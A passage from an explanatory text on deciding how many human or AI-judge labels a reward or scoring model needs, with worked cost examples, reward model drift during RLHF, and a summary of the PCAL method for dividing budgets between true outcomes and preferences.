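A team's filter keeps the top 20% of a large collection. The models trained on 16,000 and 32,000 labels agree on 97% of the documents they keep. People compare 400 pairs, each with one document that only the newer, 32,000-label model keeps and one that only the older model keeps. They prefer the newer model's document 53% of the time, with a margin of error of 5 points. Even if the true rate is 58%, the improvement affects only 3% of the kept documents. Another round would require rescoring the whole collection, which costs $3,000, so the team stops at 32,000 labels.

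When picking the best of 64 answers, the same two reward models choose different answers on 40% of prompts. On 800 of those prompts, people prefer the newer model's choice 56% of the time, with a margin of error of 3.4 points. Over all prompts, the newer model therefore wins 4.8 percentage points more often than it loses (0.4 × 12). The team buys another 32,000 labels and trains a new model. Its choices differ from the previous model's on 30% of prompts, and people prefer them 51% of the time, so its overall advantage is only 0.6 points. The team stops at 64,000 labels after checking that choosing from more answers doesn't reveal a larger difference.

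If the team uses the scores to train a language model, it has to check again whether it has enough labels as the model's answers change. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) illustrates this with a small simulation. The reward model was accurate at first but became less so as training moved the outputs away from those it had learned from, and the true reward rose and then fell. Retraining the reward model, with more weight on examples typical of the current outputs, restored its accuracy. In the invented example, the team should check a few hundred pairs of new answers after each stage of training. If agreement has dropped, it needs labels on those answers, even if the curve for the old ones was flat.

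### Dividing a budget between truth and preferences

In the worked plan, the first human check cost almost 19 times as much as the first 32,000 judge labels. Dong, Hou and colleagues (2026) study how to divide a fixed budget between expensive true outcomes and cheap preferences in *Labels or Preferences?*. Their method, Preference-Calibrated Active Learning (PCAL), starts with two AI predictions for every item. An annotator can either say which prediction is closer to the truth, for a price of 1, or supply the true outcome, which also determines the preference, for a higher price, ρ.

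PCAL uses a first batch of items with known outcomes to estimate how much each kind of label would reduce the uncertainty in the final estimate. It then gives every remaining item probabilities of getting a true outcome, a preference or neither, chosen to minimise that uncertainty within the budget. The final estimate combines all three groups and corrects for the unequal chances of selection.

Dong and colleagues prove that preferences can't fully replace true outcomes. If outcomes contain any relevant information that preferences lack, the uncertainty grows without limit as the share of items with true outcomes approaches zero. They also show that, when the allocation ignores the features of individual items, the best mix includes preferences if

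ρ > (e₁ − e₃) / (e₂ − e₃).

The quantity e₁ measures the information available with a true outcome, e₂ with only a preference, and e₃ with neither. If they are 10, 4 and 2, a true outcome adds 8 units and a preference adds 2, so preferences are worth buying when a true outcome costs more than four times as much as a preference.

The researchers used PCAL to estimate how politeness relates to hedging words such as "maybe" in 5,512 online requests. People had rated the requests for politeness, and GPT-4o-mini and a DeepSeek model provided predictions. PCAL gave narrower confidence intervals than spending the whole budget on human ratings, and its intervals contained the reference value about 90% of the time, as intended.

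The method doesn't determine when to stop collecting labels for a scoring model, because it estimates a statistic instead of training a model and takes the total budget as given. Its preferences are also free of errors, because the researchers calculated them from the human ratings. A judge's label costs far less than a human one, which favours buying many, but the formula doesn't account for a judge that is consistently wrong.
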